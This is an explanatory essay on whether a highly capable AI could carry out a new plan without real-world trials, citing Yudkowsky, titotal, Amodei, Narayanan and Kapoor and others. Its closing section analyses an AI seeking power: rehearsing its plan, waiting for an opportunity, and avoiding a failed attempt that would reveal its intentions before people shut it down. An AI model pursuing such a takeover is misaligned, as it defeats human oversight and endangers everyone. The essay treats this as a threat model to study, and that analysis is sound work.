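Today's coding agents usually need repeated trials, and their simulators sometimes mislead them. Writers on AI disagree about whether a far more capable AI could carry out a new plan successfully without a real trial. Those who think it could argue that it would build better models from less data, choose plans that tolerate errors in those models, and correct itself while acting. Doubters reply that some facts can be learned only from trials, that small errors grow, and that faster thinking does not speed up events in the world. Most of these writers are not discussing robots, and several have in mind a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task.

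### Weak modelling or missing information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, made an early case for learning from very little data in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. Aliens who run our universe as a simulation send people images by making stars flicker, one bit per second. From the first image, about 4.2 million bits, scientists work out what kind of space it shows. They test their theories by giving students an eighth of the image and seeing whether their models predict the rest. They learn how objects accelerate from the third image and have to make major revisions, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Much later, people gain access to the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and do "simulated engineering". They then trick an alien into mixing ingredients that assemble themselves into tiny machines.

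Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

Information theory allows such a large improvement. On average, one bit rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. A simulator might have 40 unknown parameters, about as many as Baik and Lee varied for their kitchen robot. Fixing each to one part in a thousand takes about 10 bits, or 400 bits in total, and a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains about 390,000 bits.

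The computational physicist titotal replied in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023) that most of those bits concern the wrong things. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than 3 trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. No webcam could detect the attraction, and more frames would mostly repeat what the first few had shown. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure such a force. titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics made by programs with no theory of gravity, so an AI that inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

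The two positions are closer than the webcam example suggests. titotal accepts that an AI could discover the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the results of the same experiments, and Yudkowsky's characters read the aliens' experimental results before they build anything. The disagreement is about facts that nobody has measured, and Yudkowsky gives no argument about them in the story, where the tiny machines simply work the first time.

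The sliding puck from the section on system identification shows how both sides can be partly right. No analyst could separate friction from lost launch speed using distances alone, but a clever one would notice the ambiguity and also time the slide. Intelligence helps an analyst identify a missing measurement but can't replace it. Identifying it helps with a first attempt if someone can take the measurement without running the plan.

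Most of the explained robot failures in the case reports fit a published list of known problems, so a more careful modeller might have avoided some of them. But better modelling alone would not have revealed that the InnoCube satellite's wheels could ignore commands for up to 20 seconds, because finding that out required data from those wheels.

### Errors that grow

Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos limits prediction at any level of intelligence. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

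Heninger (2023) works through the case of pinball, where the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. In the terms of the earlier theory section, $L$ is 5. If the uncertainty starts at $e_0$ and the disks have width $D$, it reaches the width of a disk after

$$n = \frac{\ln(D/e_0)}{\ln 5}$$

bounces. For disks 2.5 cm wide, this gives:

| Initial uncertainty | Bounces until the uncertainty is as wide as a disk |
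|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.4 |
| 0.0001 mm | 7.7 |
| 0.0000001 mm (the size of an atom) | 12.0 |

Measuring a million times more precisely therefore adds fewer than nine bounces.

In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the research group AI Impacts rejects one kind of story about superintelligence, in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a long chain of events that ends in disaster. AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could plan this, because some link in the chain would depend on something unpredictable.

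### Choosing plans that rehearse well

The usual reply is that a capable planner would not choose such a plan. In an online discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter suggests asking an AI for plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Another points out that expert pinball players keep the ball where they can control it. AI Impacts also expects a better player to win through faster reactions or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table.

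*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that if the argument from chaos were sound, it would also show that people cannot plan. The paper gives an example of controlling a chaotic system without predicting its motion. A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, swings chaotically when free, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

Correcting mistakes along the way can help even more than accurate prediction. If a plan has 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of working, the whole plan succeeds 82% of the time. If the planner can detect a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, the plan's success rate rises to 99.8%. Without retries, each step would have to work 99.99% of the time to match that rate. The calculation assumes that failures are harmless and independent. If a step fails because the simulator's physics is wrong, the retry will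 probably fail too.

Correction also requires continued contact with the system. Some commenters in the same discussion argue that a chaotic system is easy to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect later. Others reply that the planner would have to keep measuring and pushing, and that anyone with faster feedback could cancel its pushes. AI Impacts similarly argues that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day.

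It is harder to know which plans can be rehearsed well. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. By this definition, a plan can be robust only to particular disturbances, and a rehearsal tests only those the simulator includes. Alderson and Doyle warn that simulation has made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything" under idealised conditions. A system that works in those conditions usually needs only a small fraction of the complexity required to work reliably in real ones.

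A planner that compares thousands of plans and picks the one that looks most robust may therefore pick one with a weakness that the simulator doesn't model. The same selection effect inflates the score of the best policy in an inaccurate simulator. Preferring steps that have already worked in the real world, or whose failure would have minor consequences, reduces the risk. The InnoCube team, for example, chose a manoeuvre that could fail without harming the satellite. But these options aren't always available. A spacecraft cannot dock without touching something, and a new kind of machine has no track record.

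The reply that an AI could plan carefully is therefore strong when the AI can choose among many goals or many routes to the same goal, but much weaker when someone else sets the task.

### Learning at the world's pace

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he expects AI to speed up science enormously but lists several limits that would remain, including missing data, chaos and the slow pace of the outside world. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories and too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

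Experiments that build on each other are a particular bottleneck. If a project needs 30 experiments in sequence, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks of waiting for cells to grow, it takes 120 weeks. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut this to about 61 weeks, and even infinitely fast thinking could not cut it below 60. If the AI also designed better experiments, so that 15 were enough, the project would take about 30 weeks.

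Amodei thinks intelligence would find many savings of this second kind, and that some discoveries could be made from existing data. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei still envisions the AI directing laboratory experiments, though, instead of doing without them.

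Some online commenters think Amodei's essay overstates the limits. One doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way around them, because AIs could do far more thinking than people ever have. Another expects humanlike robots to make experiments at least ten times faster. That would answer the objection that experiments are slow, but an AI that relies on them would still be learning by trial and error.

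In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see tighter limits. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go in hours by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar loop, as better technology allowed more realistic driving and that driving supplied better data. But each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last because mistakes on the road are dangerous, and the process took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever a task is hard to simulate and errors have serious consequences. They also argue that societies will not, and should not, allow rapid experiments on people.

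The decades it took to develop self-driving cars do not set a minimum time for a more capable AI, since engineers used part of them to invent better sensors and learning methods. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples points to weak modelling. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tests gave the tool a clue it would not have when it was needed. A careful analyst could have found this mistake without a hospital trial, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods for catching such errors to improve.

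In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes the broadest case that practice is necessary. Reed argues that for most tasks the relevant data do not exist, so even an AI that learned a thousand times more efficiently would have nothing to learn from. Books about a task rarely record the steps of doing it, and Reed compares learning from them to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed thinks simulations can't make up for the missing data because an AI without access to real results could not tell whether it was improving. Reed also doubts that the AI could learn quickly once it started acting, since choosing a good learning method requires testing it on real problems.

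The claim that there is no relevant data is too strong for physical tasks. Hwangbo and colleagues' robot got up from the ground on its first attempt in the real world, although its motor data came from stepping. The same general laws of motion apply to both activities. Reed's argument is more convincing for tasks such as closing an investment deal, where no comparable laws link one case to another.

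### From robots to other kinds of action

Lee extends the idea of a sim-to-real gap beyond robotics. In Go, practice games follow the same rules as real ones, so the skills AlphaZero learned by playing itself worked against people. In the simulation lemma, this means $\varepsilon$ is zero. Programming languages also have exact rules, so a program should behave in use as it did in practice. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a proof that passes in training would pass anywhere.

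Most office work, by contrast, involves other people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. Lee thinks this is why AI has transformed programming and mathematics faster than law or sales, and doubts that other professions will face massive disruption in 2027 or 2028.

The pattern fits, but automatic scoring could also explain it. Computers can score a game, run a program's tests and check a proof automatically, which makes training easier. A small sim-to-real gap and automatic scoring usually occur together in Lee's examples, so the examples don't show which matters more.

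Programs can also have a large gap when they depend on something outside the computer. Alderson and Doyle describe the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996. Its flight software crashed shortly after launch, just after the backup computer had failed for the same reason. The fault was in code left over from the Ariane 4 that the new rocket did not need at that point in the flight. The software followed its rules exactly, but nobody had tested it under Ariane 5 flight conditions. The official inquiry concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. Better rehearsal could therefore have saved the rocket, even though the engineers had wrongly trusted their software.

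Even in robotics, people disagree about how far simulation can go. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), is highly confident that robots will become reliable by training in simulations built from real scenes. Vedder bases this prediction on language models, which were often confidently wrong when they only imitated text and became more reliable when developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Vedder expects robots to follow the same path, first imitating people and then practising in physics simulators. Having people correct a robot's mistakes on every new task would take too much work.

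Lee's argument exposes a weakness in this analogy. Reinforcement learning worked so well for mathematics and programming partly because the practice environment was almost the same as the real task. But a robot that practises with a simulated rope can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Jin and colleagues' results partly support Vedder's view, because reinforcement learning in simulation made their robot succeed much more often in reality, though still not reliably. But Vedder's prediction is about how dependable robots can become after extensive training, so it could come true without showing that an AI can succeed at an action unlike any before it.

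Robot results may understate what a capable AI could do outside robotics. Contact between objects is unusually hard to simulate, and most of the policies in these experiments could not reason about what their simulators left out. An AI planning a chemical process or a satellite manoeuvre might have more accurate equations and more room for error. The same results may overstate an AI's chances in plans that involve people, because people, unlike the objects a robot handles, can notice a plan and change their behaviour in response.

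### Whether the same argument binds the AI

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could achieve a great deal from little data, but he also stresses how hard first attempts are for people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares apply the point about first attempts to alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They argue that researchers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over. The methods then have to work the first time on an AI that could take over, because a failure might leave nobody able to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

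An AI trying to take power would have a similar problem. It could rehearse parts of its plan but not the whole, and people might shut it down if the attempt failed. Anyone who argues that people's first attempts usually fail but the AI's would succeed therefore has to explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that the AI would have better models, as in Yudkowsky's story. How much this helps depends on whether the facts it needs are already in its data. Another possible explanation is that the two tasks differ in difficulty. An alignment method has to keep working in every situation the AI later encounters. If there were 100 independent kinds of situation and the method had a 99% chance of working in each, it would have only a 37% chance of working in all of them. An AI seeking power needs just one plan to work, and it can wait for a good opportunity. However, it may get only one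 attempt, since a failure could reveal its intentions.

The argument also applies to people who find the sim-to-real gap reassuring. If an AI's rehearsals are a poor guide to its first real attempt, safety tests on weaker AIs may be a poor guide to how a stronger one will behave. An AI building a more capable successor meant to share its goals would have this problem too.
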